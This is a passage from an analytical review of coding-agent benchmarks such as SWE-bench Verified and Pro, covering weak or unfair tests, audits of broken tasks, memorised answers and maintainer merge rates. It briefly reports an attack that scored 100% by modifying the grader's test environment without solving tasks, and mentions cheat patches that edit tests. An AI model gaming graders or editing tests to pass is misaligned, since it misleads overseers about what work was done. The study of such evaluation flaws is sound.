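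Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined fewer systems but tested each patch much more thoroughly. They took all 877 passing patches from three agents on Verified and first ran all of each project's test files, not only those that the original pull request had changed. They ignored tests with unstable results and failures that concerned only coding style. On average, 7.8% of each agent's passing patches failed this wider set of tests, which lowered the scores by 4.5 points. This step required only extra computing time, because the projects' developers had already written the tests.

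Next, they built PatchDiff, a tool for finding differences in behaviour that no existing test covers. It gives a language model the agent's patch, the reference fix and the surrounding code, and prompts the model for a test that passes with one and fails with the other. PatchDiff then runs each test 20 times on both versions to discard unreliable ones. It found a difference in behaviour for 29.6% of the passing patches.

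| Agent | Official score | After all developer tests | Without any patch that behaves differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeStory | 62.2% | 57.0% | 44.0% |
| LearnByInteract | 60.2% | 55.6% | 40.8% |
| OpenHands | 53.0% | 49.2% | 38.6% |

A patch can differ from the reference fix and still be right, so the last column is not a corrected score. Wang and colleagues therefore examined 77 of the divergent patches by hand. They judged 22 to be wrong and 4 to be right, and could not decide about the other 51.

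One of the wrong patches concerns geometric points in SymPy. When a user switched off automatic evaluation and created an ordinary point such as (1, 2), SymPy raised an error saying that imaginary coordinates were not permitted. The developer fixed the faulty check, whereas CodeStory's patch skipped it whenever evaluation was off. This removed the error but also let SymPy accept points that did have imaginary coordinates, a case the official tests did not cover.

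If the other divergent patches are wrong as often as the sampled ones, about 11% of all passes are wrong, and the three agents' scores are about 6.4 points too high (the paper's abstract gives 6.2). This is many times the loss Yu and colleagues measured. Most of the difference comes from running the developers' remaining tests, which Yu and colleagues did not do, and the rest depends on an extrapolation from 22 patches. An inflation of around five points seems well supported for these agents, but anything beyond that is less certain.

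The 51 undecided patches are a harder problem than the wrong ones. In one Matplotlib task, saving a chart to a file caused an error because the chart contained a link to the window displaying it. The agent's patch and the reference fix both fix the error, but after the file is loaded, the link is still available with the reference fix and empty with the agent's patch. The issue doesn't mention which behaviour the user wanted. A stricter test based on the reference fix would reject the agent's patch, but it would also be a new wide test of the kind that OpenAI complained about. Brand and Denain also argue that tests only the reference fix can pass may make a task impossible. When the description is incomplete, adding tests can replace wrongly accepted patches with wrongly rejected ones, so a better description is needed to settle what counts as correct.

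In an earlier study, *SWE-Bench+*, Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024) manually checked the patches from SWE-agent with GPT-4 that passed the tests on the full benchmark. They reported that some tests were too weak and that some issues gave away the solution. They then built a new collection from issues posted after the models' training ended, leaving out any that contained the answer. Pass rates fell, but weak tests remained a problem, as one would expect if the weakness comes from reusing developers' tests, however recent they are.

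Brand and Denain dispute the complaint about solutions in the issues. They regard these hints as a normal part of the work, because people who report bugs often suggest a fix and many projects ask them to. This seems right for a benchmark that claims to represent real bug reports, but a pass on such a task is weaker evidence that the agent can find a solution by itself.

Wrong passes can also be deliberate. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) cites an attack that solved no tasks but scored 100% on both SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. The official grader ran its tests in an environment that the submitted patch could modify, and accepted whatever results they produced. The attack shows that an agent can pass without repairing the program, though it doesn't imply that any published score is fraudulent.

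### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro

Scale AI had added requirements and function names to Pro's task descriptions, but these apparently did not prevent all unfair failures. In July 2026 OpenAI reported an audit of Pro's 731 public tasks. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. The flagged tasks then went through two separate reviews.

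In one review, AI agents based on OpenAI's Codex inspected each flagged task. They could run the tests and search the project for conventions that might clarify a vague instruction, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other review, five experienced software engineers assessed each flagged task and formed an opinion before seeing the automated analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. OpenAI based its estimate of about 30% on these two counts, as well as its decision to withdraw its five-month-old recommendation of Pro.

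Unlike the 59.4% for Verified, this is an estimate for the whole benchmark. It still depends heavily on the automated filter, because the engineers didn't review the 445 unflagged tasks and any faults there remain uncounted. The engineers presumably also knew that every task they reviewed had been flagged. A better design would have mixed in some unflagged tasks to measure how often the engineers called those broken.

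OpenAI sorted the faults into four groups: tests that are too strict, descriptions that omit something the tests require, descriptions that point towards the wrong behaviour, and tests that check too little of the requested feature, so incomplete patches can pass. The engineers considered this last fault the main one in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent review.

### How a model can score 80.3% when 30% of the tasks are broken

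The best reported score on Pro's public tasks before the audit was 80.3%, or about 587 of 731. If the engineers were right that 249 tasks were broken, 482 were sound. A system that solved every sound task would need to pass 105 broken ones to reach 587. Using the agent review's count of 200 broken tasks, it would need to pass 56.

An agent can therefore pass some broken tasks. Tests that check too little make a task easier, and the engineers' 9.4% comes to about 69 such tasks. Even if the best system passed all of these, it would need another 36 passes from tasks with other faults. Some of those could come from good guesses. An agent may infer the original developer's function name from the project's naming habits, or add a sensible feature that the tests check but the description left out. It could also reproduce the original fix from its training data. The engineers may also have judged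 some tasks too harshly, in which case an ordinary correct solution would pass.

Nobody can correct the score by subtracting 30 points, or by dividing 80.3% by the share of sound tasks, which would give more than 100%. The 587 passes include an unknown number of incomplete patches, and the 144 failures include an unknown number of correct ones. These errors partly cancel out in the total, but not necessarily equally for every model. A model that changes only what the description asks for would lose more from tests that check for unrequested features than a model that tends to add such features.

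### OpenAI's interest and Scale AI's revision

OpenAI sells coding models and competes on these benchmarks, so it has an interest in which ones people trust. A finding that flaws in the benchmark cause many failures is convenient for a company whose scores have stopped rising. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI published its findings on both benchmarks without the labels for individual tasks. He also notes that when OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it featured a score of 73.1% on an internal test, "Expert-SWE", without describing what the test contains or how it was checked.

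One reason to believe the audits anyway is that OpenAI was criticising its own earlier judgement in both reports, since it had helped to create Verified and had recommended Pro. Another is that its two examples from Verified are public, so anyone can compare the tests with the issues.

The best support comes from Pro's maker, Scale AI, whose closest thing to a reply is a revised benchmark. Zhang and colleagues cite Scale AI release notes from September 2026 for this revision. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports that 480 of the original tasks, or 66%, had defects and had to be repaired or withdrawn. This is more than twice OpenAI's estimate, but the count is broader and includes faults in the software environment and descriptions that give away the tests. For the new version, 23 engineers spent 404 hours judging every suspected fault. They checked each repair by having someone implement the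 task again without seeing the existing solution.

*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) independently compared 71 tasks that appear in both versions. The revision changed only the wording of the description or requirements in 37, the tests but not the reference fix in 28, and the reference fix in 3. The other 3 had no important changes. In these tasks, incomplete or misleading text was a more common reason for revision than bad tests.

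On the revised main set of 642 tasks, Claude Opus 5 scores 99.4%, Gemini 3.8 Flash 94.9% and a model called Inkling 89.9%. These scores fit OpenAI's view that many of the remaining failures on Pro were not the models' fault, but they don't prove it, because some of these models are newer than the ones that scored around 80%, and clearer descriptions can also make a task easier. Claude Opus 5 fails only about four tasks, so the repaired benchmark can hardly distinguish it from a better model. Presumably for this reason, Scale AI's revision comes with a separate set of 51 hard tasks.

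### Writing the tasks and tests by hand

OpenAI concluded that experienced developers should write new benchmarks specifically for testing models. DeepSWE, which appeared in July 2026, takes this approach. It has 113 original tasks from 91 repositories, with tests written from the task description instead of inherited from a pull request. The tests should therefore accept any solution that satisfies the description.

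Zhang and colleagues called DeepSWE's tests the strongest they had examined, but still found gaps in them. They took the reference fix for each of 106 tasks, removed one block of changes at a time and reran the tests. In 36 tasks, at least one of these reduced fixes still passed all the tests. When they removed a single line from the reference fixes in SWE-bench Verified, nearly all of them failed the official tests. This is probably because many fixes in Verified are only a few lines long, so losing one usually matters, while a large feature has many parts and the test writer has to remember to cover them all.

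However, some of the 36 tasks may not have faulty tests. Developers sometimes tidy up nearby code while fixing a problem, and the solution would still be complete without those changes. Wang and colleagues found such irrelevant changes in SWE-bench's reference fixes.

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) goes further in checking its tests. Engineers from the freelance network Toptal wrote its 100 tasks for software projects they knew well. The typical description is 148 words long, and the typical reference solution changes 471 lines. Before the benchmark accepts a task, the reference solution must score 100%, while the untouched program and a version with only an added comment must both score zero. To test the grader further, 35 tasks include alternative solutions that must pass, and 30 include patches that cheat, for example by editing the tests, and must fail.

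The scoring replaces SWE-bench's all-or-nothing rule with partial credit. Each task has several criteria with weights w that add up to 1, and a run earns a value c between 0 and 1 on each. The score is

- 0, if the run breaks an absolute condition, such as leaving the project's own tests unchanged;
- the smaller of Σwc and a fixed limit, if it misses an essential requirement;
- Σwc in all other cases.

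Suppose a patch earns 0.85 on the criteria but misses an essential requirement, which limits its score on that task to 0.60. If the patch also edited the project's tests when the task forbids this, it would score 0.

Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, a difference too small to be statistically reliable. Only about a quarter of their runs earned full credit. These scores leave much more room for improvement than those on Pro's revised version, but Vrdoljak and colleagues selected the final 100 tasks partly because current models found them difficult. The audit of Verified showed that faulty tests are concentrated among tasks that models often fail. The checks on the reference solution don't rule out such tests, because a test can accept that solution and reject other correct ones. Alternative solutions address this problem, but 65 of the 100 tasks have none. Vrdoljak and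 colleagues plan to have an independent judge examine a sample of the grading and to publish how often the judge disagrees, but for now it is unknown how many of the low scores are unfair.

They also keep 76 of the tasks private so that companies can't train on them, but this prevents outsiders from inspecting those tasks for faults. OpenAI could audit Pro only because 731 of its tasks were public.

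### An audit trail for every score

Ganhotra proposes that everyone who publishes such scores follow the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would record how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, what the makers did to keep answers out of training data, and how much uncertainty remains. Publishers would also report the score on any part of the benchmark that is cleaner than the rest. He wants the same rule for companies' internal benchmarks.

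A second score that excluded broken tasks would have been useful for Pro. If OpenAI had released its list of 249 broken tasks, anyone with the results of the system that scored 80.3% could have recalculated its score on the other 482. They could also have counted how many broken tasks each competing model passed, to see whether the faults had changed the ranking. Scale AI and others could also have challenged OpenAI's judgments of individual tasks.

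The proposed trail could leak answers, depending on what it includes. A list of faulty task numbers reveals little, but a list of the unstated details that tests require is close to an answer key, and once public it can end up in the next model's training data. For a benchmark still in use, it would be safer to add those details to the task descriptions, as Scale AI did in its revision, and publish a record of the changes.

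## Models that have already seen the answers

Even a benchmark with clear tasks and fair tests can give a misleading score if the model's training data included the tasks or their solutions, a problem researchers call contamination. Hidden tests can't detect it, because a patch the model remembers passes just as well as one it worked out. SWE-bench is especially exposed because its problems and solutions come from some of the most popular public code.

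### How the answers get into training data

AI companies train language models on public text and code, and OpenAI notes that many of these companies train on the repositories from which SWE-bench drew its tasks. Later versions of Django usually still contain the repairs that the Django tasks ask for. The issues and pull requests are on GitHub, and the project's release notes describe new features in plain English. Models can also see the answers through the benchmark itself. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that public tasks, reference fixes, tests and leaderboard results can all enter training data and the cycles in which a company repeatedly tests and adjusts a new model.

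*Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?* (Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan, 2025) cites two earlier estimates of the overlap between the benchmark and models' training data. In the first, 94% of SWE-bench's issues dated from before the most common models' training data ends, which doesn't establish whether the models had seen them. In the second, researchers searched the training data of StarCoder, an open model, and found overlaps with 10.6% of SWE-bench Verified.

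OpenAI wrote HumanEval's problems by hand so that models would not have seen them in training, but that protection ended when it published them. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, when given task 66 and allowed to keep writing after its answer, wrote out tasks 67 to 70 in order, each with OpenAI's solution, and copied the typo "examble". It reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval's tasks in this way, compared with 9.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base, so exposure differs greatly between models.

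### Recall, familiarity and ordinary knowledge

The task django-11099 illustrates how many things "the model has seen this before" can mean. Django's username check accepted names that ended in a line break because its pattern ended in `$`, which in Python also matches just before a final line break. The fix changes two lines of `django/contrib/auth/validators.py`, replacing `$` with `\Z`, which matches only at the very end.

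A model might reproduce this patch from memory without reading the issue. Passing by such verbatim recall is no evidence of skill at repairing programs. A model might instead remember that Django keeps its username checks in that file, go straight there and then work out the fix. Django's own developers also have this familiarity with the codebase, which helps with work on Django but not with a company's private code. Or the model might know only how `$` and `\Z` differ, which is ordinary knowledge that many experienced Python programmers share and that a benchmark has no reason to exclude.

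Whether familiarity with a repository inflates a score depends on what the reader wants to predict. Someone choosing an agent to maintain Django should want it to know Django already, but someone choosing an agent for a codebase it has not seen should discount whatever familiarity added to the score.

### Naming the faulty file from the issue alone

A model that names the right file before seeing any code must be using clues in the issue or its memory. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave ten OpenAI and Anthropic models only the project's name and the issue text, then asked which file to change. They counted an answer as correct if it matched any file in the reference fix. To see how well models could do by guessing, they repeated the test on other tasks from SWE-bench, on newer issues from the same projects, and on seven other popular projects, including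 NumPy, pandas and PyTorch.

| Tasks | Number | o3 | Average of the ten models |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 76% | 67.0% |
| Rest of SWE-bench (sample) | 200 | 69% | 63.5% |
| Newer issues, same projects | 217 | 59% | 50.0% |
| Other popular projects | 245 | 55% | 50.4% |

(The text of the paper gives 53% as the maximum for other projects, but its chart has 55% for o3.)

The small drop from Verified to the rest of SWE-bench may be due to clarity rather than memory, because OpenAI selected Verified's issues for being clear. Clarity probably doesn't explain the next drop, of 13.5 points, because the rest of SWE-bench includes the tasks that OpenAI's reviewers rejected as unclear. Issues that mention the file's path don't explain it either. When Liang and colleagues removed issues with explicit paths or import lines, o3 still scored 70% on Verified and 50% on the newer issues.

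The lower scores on other projects have been interpreted as a bias towards SWE-bench's 12 repositories. But the models did no better on newer issues from those same repositories than on NumPy or PyTorch. They seem to have an advantage only on the older tasks, as one would expect if they had seen those particular issues and fixes. Another possible explanation is that the newer issues are harder to locate, for example because they concern files that didn't exist when the training data ended.

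In a test closer to verbatim recall, the researchers deleted the functions that the reference fix had changed and asked models to write them. They then measured what share of the five-token sequences (tokens are words or symbols) matched the developer's version. Claude 4 Opus reached 34.9% on Verified, 18.2% on newer issues and 13.9% on other projects. Two programmers who write the same function will share some phrases, so the differences between these scores matter more than the 34.9% itself.

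Prathifkumar and colleagues used a harder version of the file test, which required the model to name every file in the fix. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so for 65% of Verified's tasks but only 12.2% of issues from five other Python projects. They argue that the task should be logically impossible with so little information. This is an overstatement, because the model named at least one correct file in 43% of the issues from the other projects. Naming every file is also harder when a fix covers several, and the gap between 12.2% and 43% suggests that many fixes in those projects did.

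In their tests with a list of the project's file paths, Claude 3.5 found at least one correct file in 83.6% of Verified's tasks and 87.2% of a set of issues from January 2025. Without the list, it scored 72.8% and 34.9%. Much of its advantage on Verified over the newer issues therefore came from already knowing the file names, which is familiarity with the codebase and not necessarily memory of the solution.

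*Cross-Context Verification* (2026) proposes checking for memorisation differently, by giving a model the same problem in several separate sessions and measuring how much its answers vary. A model should repeat a memorised solution each time, but it should also repeat an obvious one, and about a third of Verified's reference fixes change only one or two lines.

### What three models recalled under questioning

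For its February 2026 report on Verified, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each task. GPT-5 received the task's identifier, description, reference fix and tests, and could vary its approach over up to 15 turns to draw out details. A separate model judged how much new information each reply contained. Another model then checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away.

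GPT-5.2 received the identifier django-11451 and part of a sentence about avoiding a database query when `username` is `None`. It named the correct file and method and wrote the condition the developer added, `if username is None or password is None`. OpenAI calls this the exact reference fix, but the model put the condition too early. The real code first checks whether the username arrived under another name, such as an email field. With GPT-5.2's version, users whose username arrived that way couldn't log in.

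Claude Opus 4.5 received the identifier astropy-13236 and a short description of the issue. It named the file and the method, and quoted a comment and the four lines of code below it word for word. The developer's fix deleted those lines. Since they were in the public code before the fix, the quotation shows that the model recalled code from the repository, but not that it had seen the fix.

**Gemini 3 Flash** received only the identifier django-11099, which refers to the username task described above. It produced details of the task description and the complete change from `$` to `\Z`, with the correct line numbers. Knowledge of Python can't explain this, because the prompt didn't mention usernames or line breaks. Of the three examples, this is the clearest evidence that a model had seen the task and its solution.

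OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks each model could recall, and an interrogator that already has the answer and gets 15 attempts will draw out memorized material that might never appear in normal use. The same procedure found fewer and milder cases in SWE-bench Pro, where no model reproduced a complete reference fix.

### A parameter from a later release

In the task django-14725, a developer added a way to stop a group of forms from creating new database records. The hidden tests turn it on with a parameter named `edit_only`, but the task description doesn't explicitly require that name.

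GPT-5.2 got the name right. In its reasoning, it recalled an "`edit_only` parameter maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2" and noted that the code in front of it might be older than that. The parameter did first appear in Django 4.1. A programmer who uses a recent version of Django could also know this as ordinary knowledge of the library, but nobody could have learned it from the issue and the old code alone. Passing depended on that one detail, so the unfair test ended up testing memory.

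This was one of the 31 tasks that GPT-5.2 solved even though OpenAI had judged them almost impossible. Together they add 6.2 percentage points to its score on Verified. The model probably didn't solve all of them from memory, but contamination could still have raised its score by more than 6.2 points, because memory could also help with fair tasks.

Scores have since risen far above what would be possible without such help if OpenAI's audit were right. On 1 September 2026, the testing company Vals AI listed Claude Opus 5 at 97.00% on Verified, or about 15 failures in 500 tasks. Even if all 15 were among the 82 tasks that OpenAI considered faulty, the model passed the other 67. Either many of those tasks were fairer than OpenAI thought, or models are supplying details that the descriptions leave out.

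Newer evidence suggests that hidden tests themselves have entered training data. One task in Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of command-line work, asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, when asked to list its instructions, included the vocal ranges that the hidden tests check, although the instructions gave none. Vocal ranges are in music textbooks, so this case alone proves little. But an automated judge found rules that the tests check and the instructions omit in the model's work on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor, Kimi K3.

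### Why recall doesn't give the size of the effect

These probes show that a model has seen a solution, but it might have solved the task anyway. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* counts every reproduced task as a failure, which lowers ERNIE's HumanEval score from 100% to 3.66%. The lower score is the percentage of all HumanEval tasks that ERNIE solved with no detected leak. It would reflect ERNIE's real ability only if ERNIE would have failed every memorised task without having seen the solution.

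In one test, exposure made no measurable difference to success. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave models the first 40% of a block of changes from its benchmark's reference fixes and asked for the rest. Anthropic's Fable 5 reproduced 15.1% of the blocks almost word for word. It did the same for 14.5% of other code from those repositories that was older than its training cut-off, so it apparently hadn't memorised the benchmark any more than the rest of the repositories. Among models with enough memorised repositories for a comparison, none passed tasks from those repositories measurably more often than tasks from the others.

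*Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?* (2025) also argues that contamination has a limited effect, citing the original SWE-bench paper's finding that difficulty did not depend on an issue's date. But the original paper tested models from before SWE-bench became famous, so its finding can't rule out an effect from the later spread of the benchmark and its answers.

Some companies now remove tasks that their models may have memorised. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), Anthropic's release notes for Claude Opus 4.7 describe screening Verified, Pro and Multilingual for signs of memorisation and excluding flagged tasks from the headline scores. This is better than ignoring the problem, but it depends on how well the screen detects memorisation, and the remaining tasks may differ in difficulty from those removed.

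### Comparisons with fresh tasks

A model can't have trained on an issue written after its training ended. *SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) describes an automatic system that collects new GitHub issues and their fixes, prepares the software and checks the tests. Its leaderboard marks any result that includes issues older than the model's release. Every model uses the same simple scaffold and attempts each task five times. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar collection built at Microsoft, with 1,319 tasks from January 2024 to April 2025. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a newer batch of tasks from SWE-rebench. In each row below, the same model and scaffold attempted both sets of tasks.

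| Model | Verified | Newer tasks | Source of newer tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.7% | 21.3% | SWE-rebench, March–April 2025 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.1% | 11.2% | SWE-rebench, March–April 2025 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 11.3% | 9.3% | SWE-rebench, March–April 2025 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 43.2% | 19.3% | SWE-bench Live, 2024–25 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 17.3% | SWE-rebench, March 2026 |

These gaps cannot be attributed entirely to contamination because switching to a newer benchmark also changes the tasks, as *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out. Human reviewers had removed unclear and unfair tasks from Verified, while SWE-rebench relies on automatic checks. Badertdinov and colleagues warn that some SWE-rebench tasks may be unsolvable from the issue alone.

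The fixes in SWE-bench Live are also larger. They average 102.6 changed lines across 3.3 files, about three times as many lines as in the original SWE-bench. Claude 3.7 solved 48% of the Live tasks whose fix changed fewer than five lines in one file, but under 10% of those whose fix covered three or more files or over 100 lines.

Two comparisons within SWE-bench Live suggest that exposure to a repository has a modest effect. Claude 3.7 solved 22.96% of the 216 tasks from projects that are also in SWE-bench and 18.89% of the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. Its success rate also showed no clear trend across tasks from early 2024 to early 2025. Its training data ended in about November 2024, so the rate should have fallen for the latest tasks if having an issue in the training data helped much. Neither comparison covers the 500 tasks in Verified, which have circulated far more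 widely.

Scores on fresh tasks also vary from batch to batch. The news site AI-Radar reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 51.7% of SWE-rebench's 48 tasks for January 2026 and 65.3% of the 57 tasks for February (*SWE-rebench*). The model hadn't improved in between, but with about 50 tasks, a difference of 14 points can arise by chance. The February update also removed an 80-step limit and some worked demonstrations, according to AI Productivity. A single monthly result is therefore a poor basis for estimating contamination. *SWE-rebench leaderboard* (Andriushchenko, 2026) now lists 860 tasks, so larger samples are possible.

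### The same tasks under different names

Chen, Yang and colleagues avoided the problem of unequal tasks by keeping Verified's bugs and changing how the code looks. They reworded the issue, renamed files and functions, reordered the code and rewrote the parts near the bug without changing what they do. Django's `QuerySet`, for example, might become `LedgerSuite`. A translation program converted the agent's commands and edits back to the original names so the official tests could grade the patch.

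GPT-5.4-mini's score fell from 46.8% to 35.6%, GPT-5.1's from 44.6% to 36.2%, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's from 72.8% to 66.8%. Renaming alone lowered each model's score by 6.0 to 7.4 points, while rewording the issue lowered it by at most 2.0. The agents also took much longer to navigate the code. In one Django task, an agent needed 217 actions instead of 37 to produce the same patch.

The disguise might simply make any code harder to understand, since `QuerySet` is a more helpful name than `LedgerSuite` for a set of database queries. To check this, Chen, Yang and colleagues disguised 110 SWE-rebench tasks from March 2026, after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model solved 17.27% of them with or without the disguise. It took 8% more actions with the disguise, compared with 76% more on Verified.

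This is the best available way to separate familiarity from difficulty, but the control is weaker than it looks because a score of 17.27% is only 19 solved tasks. If the disguise had reduced this score by the same proportion as on Verified, the model would have solved only four or five fewer tasks, a drop that is hard to distinguish from chance. The small rise in actions is better evidence that familiarity with the original code helped on Verified.

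If lost familiarity caused the entire 11.2-point loss, it accounts for over a third of GPT-5.4-mini's 29.5-point gap between Verified and the fresh tasks. The rest could be because the fresh tasks are harder, or because some memorization survives renaming. A model that has memorized the idea behind a fix can still apply it to a function with another name.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also reports an experiment that changed the requirements or starting code of 89 DeepSWE tasks. Kimi K3.1 Pro's score fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's from 75.8% to 62.5%. These drops are consistent with training aimed at the original tasks, but the altered tasks may also be harder.

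### Private code

Vrdoljak and colleagues group the defences against contamination into collecting tasks after a model's training ends, keeping tasks private, and writing original tasks whose solutions were never public. Newly collected tasks no longer prevent contamination once a later model trains on them. Agents have also sometimes had access to solutions inside the test environment. The locked procedure in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* prevents this, but it can't remove what a model learned in training.

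Models should be less likely to have seen code that a company has never published. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (September 2026) is a small vendor study with ten tasks in private code licensed from companies. In one task, the agent has to make a billing service charge the right tax for each business and report the sales to a tax authority. Each of eight combinations of model and scaffold attempted every task eight times. Fable 5.1 in Claude Code succeeded in 38.8% of its attempts, GPT-6 Astra in Codex CLI in 33.8%, and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex CLI in 16.2%.

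GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.2% on Verified in the Vals AI results, 80 points above the private-task score. We can't attribute the whole difference to contamination, because the private tasks come with brief instructions and can involve several connected services, while a typical Verified task is a small repair in one Python project. Each private task is worth ten points, so replacing two or three of them could change how the models rank.

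## Whether maintainers would accept a patch that passes

On a real project, a patch that passes every test still needs approval from a maintainer, who reads the changes. Maintainers want code that other developers can follow and that fits the project, for instance by using an existing function instead of adding a near copy. They prefer patches that don't rewrite unrelated code, because extra changes take longer to check and can break more. They also look for side effects on existing users.

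*SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Pydantic, a Python package for checking data. A contributor wrote a feature that left certain extra fields out of a program's output. It worked, but it changed a public data format that other programs relied on. A reviewer suggested an optional setting instead, and the contributor switched to that. Both versions would have passed a test of the new feature alone.

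### METR's study with four maintainers

In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a study of how often maintainers would merge patches that pass SWE-bench Verified. Four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest, reviewed 296 patches that agents had written for 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The official tests had passed 265 of the patches, and METR used the 31 that failed to check how often good patches fail the tests.

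The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, as they would any other contribution, and accepted each one or requested changes. METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written each patch. It also spread patches for the same issue over separate rounds, and found no sign that seeing an issue repeatedly made reviewers harsher or more lenient. Some conditions favoured the agents, since METR deleted leftover debugging files and asked reviewers to overlook missing tests. But the reviewers couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks, because the code was too old.

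Reviewers disagree about what is good enough, so some rejections say little about the patch. To measure this, METR mixed in 47 reference fixes, which the projects had really merged. The maintainers accepted only about 68% of them. They rated the average reference fix as 90% of the way to being mergeable, which suggests that many of the rejections were about final details. METR then divided every merge rate by this baseline:

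adjusted merge rate = merge rate / 0.68

If the maintainers would merge a model's patches on 34% of tasks, its adjusted rate is therefore 50%. Every reference fix passes the tests, so the baseline for the tests is 100% and test scores stay the same.

The average gap between test scores and merge rates was 34.9 percentage points before the adjustment and 24.2 after it. These figures imply that the average model passed the tests on about 57.6% of tasks and that maintainers would have merged its patch on about 22.7%. Dividing 22.7% by 0.68 gives an adjusted merge rate of 33.4%, which is 24.2 points, or about 42%, lower than the test score. METR describes this reduction as roughly half.

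METR's error margins leave out the uncertainty in the baseline, which is considerable because it rests on only 47 patches. The true baseline could plausibly be 13 points higher or lower than the measured 68%. At 55% the gap would shrink to about 16 points, and at 81% it would grow to about 30. Maintainers may also have recognised some reference fixes despite the blinding, because that code is already in the project. If that made them more lenient, the baseline is too high and the gap is overstated. The existence of a gap seems well supported, but 24 points is only a rough estimate of its size.

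METR also counted every patch that failed the tests as one that maintainers would reject. In its small check, a valid patch had failed the tests on one of 27 issues. OpenAI's audit of Verified found unfair tests more often than that, so METR may have slightly underestimated how many of the agents' patches maintainers would accept.

### Results by model and reasons for rejection

METR also converted its results into time horizons. A model's time horizon is the task length, measured by how long a human takes, at which the model succeeds half the time.

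| Model | Patches reviewed that passed the tests | Time horizon, judged by tests | Time horizon, judged by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

METR warns that these estimates are unstable because the tasks in Verified vary too little in length. Although GPT-5 passed the tests about as often as the two newest Claude models, its horizon by the maintainers' standard was no longer than that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which passed half as often. METR found GPT-5's code quality substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models.

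Maintainers gave one main reason for each rejection. Some patches were badly written or ignored the project's standards, some broke other code, and some did not fix the reported problem. The last group passed only because the tests were weak, so part of the gap comes from inadequate testing rather than maintainers' taste.

The mix of reasons for failure changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found that more of its patches passed without solving the problem. Claude Opus 4 gained little in merge rate over Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but on many tasks where the older model's patch had failed the tests, Opus 4's failed only on code quality. A badly written fix is usually closer to being useful than a wrong one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on code quality.

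The gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. One maintainer reviewed all the pytest patches, so the large gap there may partly reflect that maintainer's strictness.

The evidence that the gap was widening is much weaker. Merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. Without GPT-5, which was not the top model on this benchmark at its release, the difference falls to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, merge rates rose faster than test scores. Five models are too few to tell whether the gap was widening.

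### First drafts and finished work

METR does not claim to have found a limit on what the agents can do. Each agent had one attempt and never saw the maintainers' comments. Human contributors usually revise their work after a review, and the reference fixes are the versions that projects finally merged, so the study compares the agents' first drafts with finished work. An agent told to "use the existing function" might have fixed the problem quickly. METR also thinks better instructions could resolve many of the complaints about quality and project standards.

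The study shows that a 58% pass rate does not mean an agent will produce mergeable patches for 58% of issues without further human effort. How much effort the rest would need is a separate question, which METR suggests studying by timing the whole process up to a finished patch.

The study also tested old models, the newest of which, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in September 2025. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* pointed out that the study didn't cover GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.5, which were already in use. It also reported a comment from Joel Becker, one of the study's researchers, that even a tenfold performance gap closes fast if capabilities double every three to six months. Current models pass nearly all of Verified, but the study doesn't show how many of those patches a maintainer would merge.

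### Turning review comments into tests

Reviewing patches takes maintainers a lot of time, so researchers have looked for ways to score acceptability automatically. SWE-Gate, by He and colleagues, does this with a second set of tests. They used a language model to search real code reviews for requirements that a program can check, such as keeping an old interface working, and dropped comments about naming, formatting and documentation. An agent then found a suitable place in another project, introduced a bug there, and wrote functional tests for the bug and constraint tests for the reviewer's requirement.

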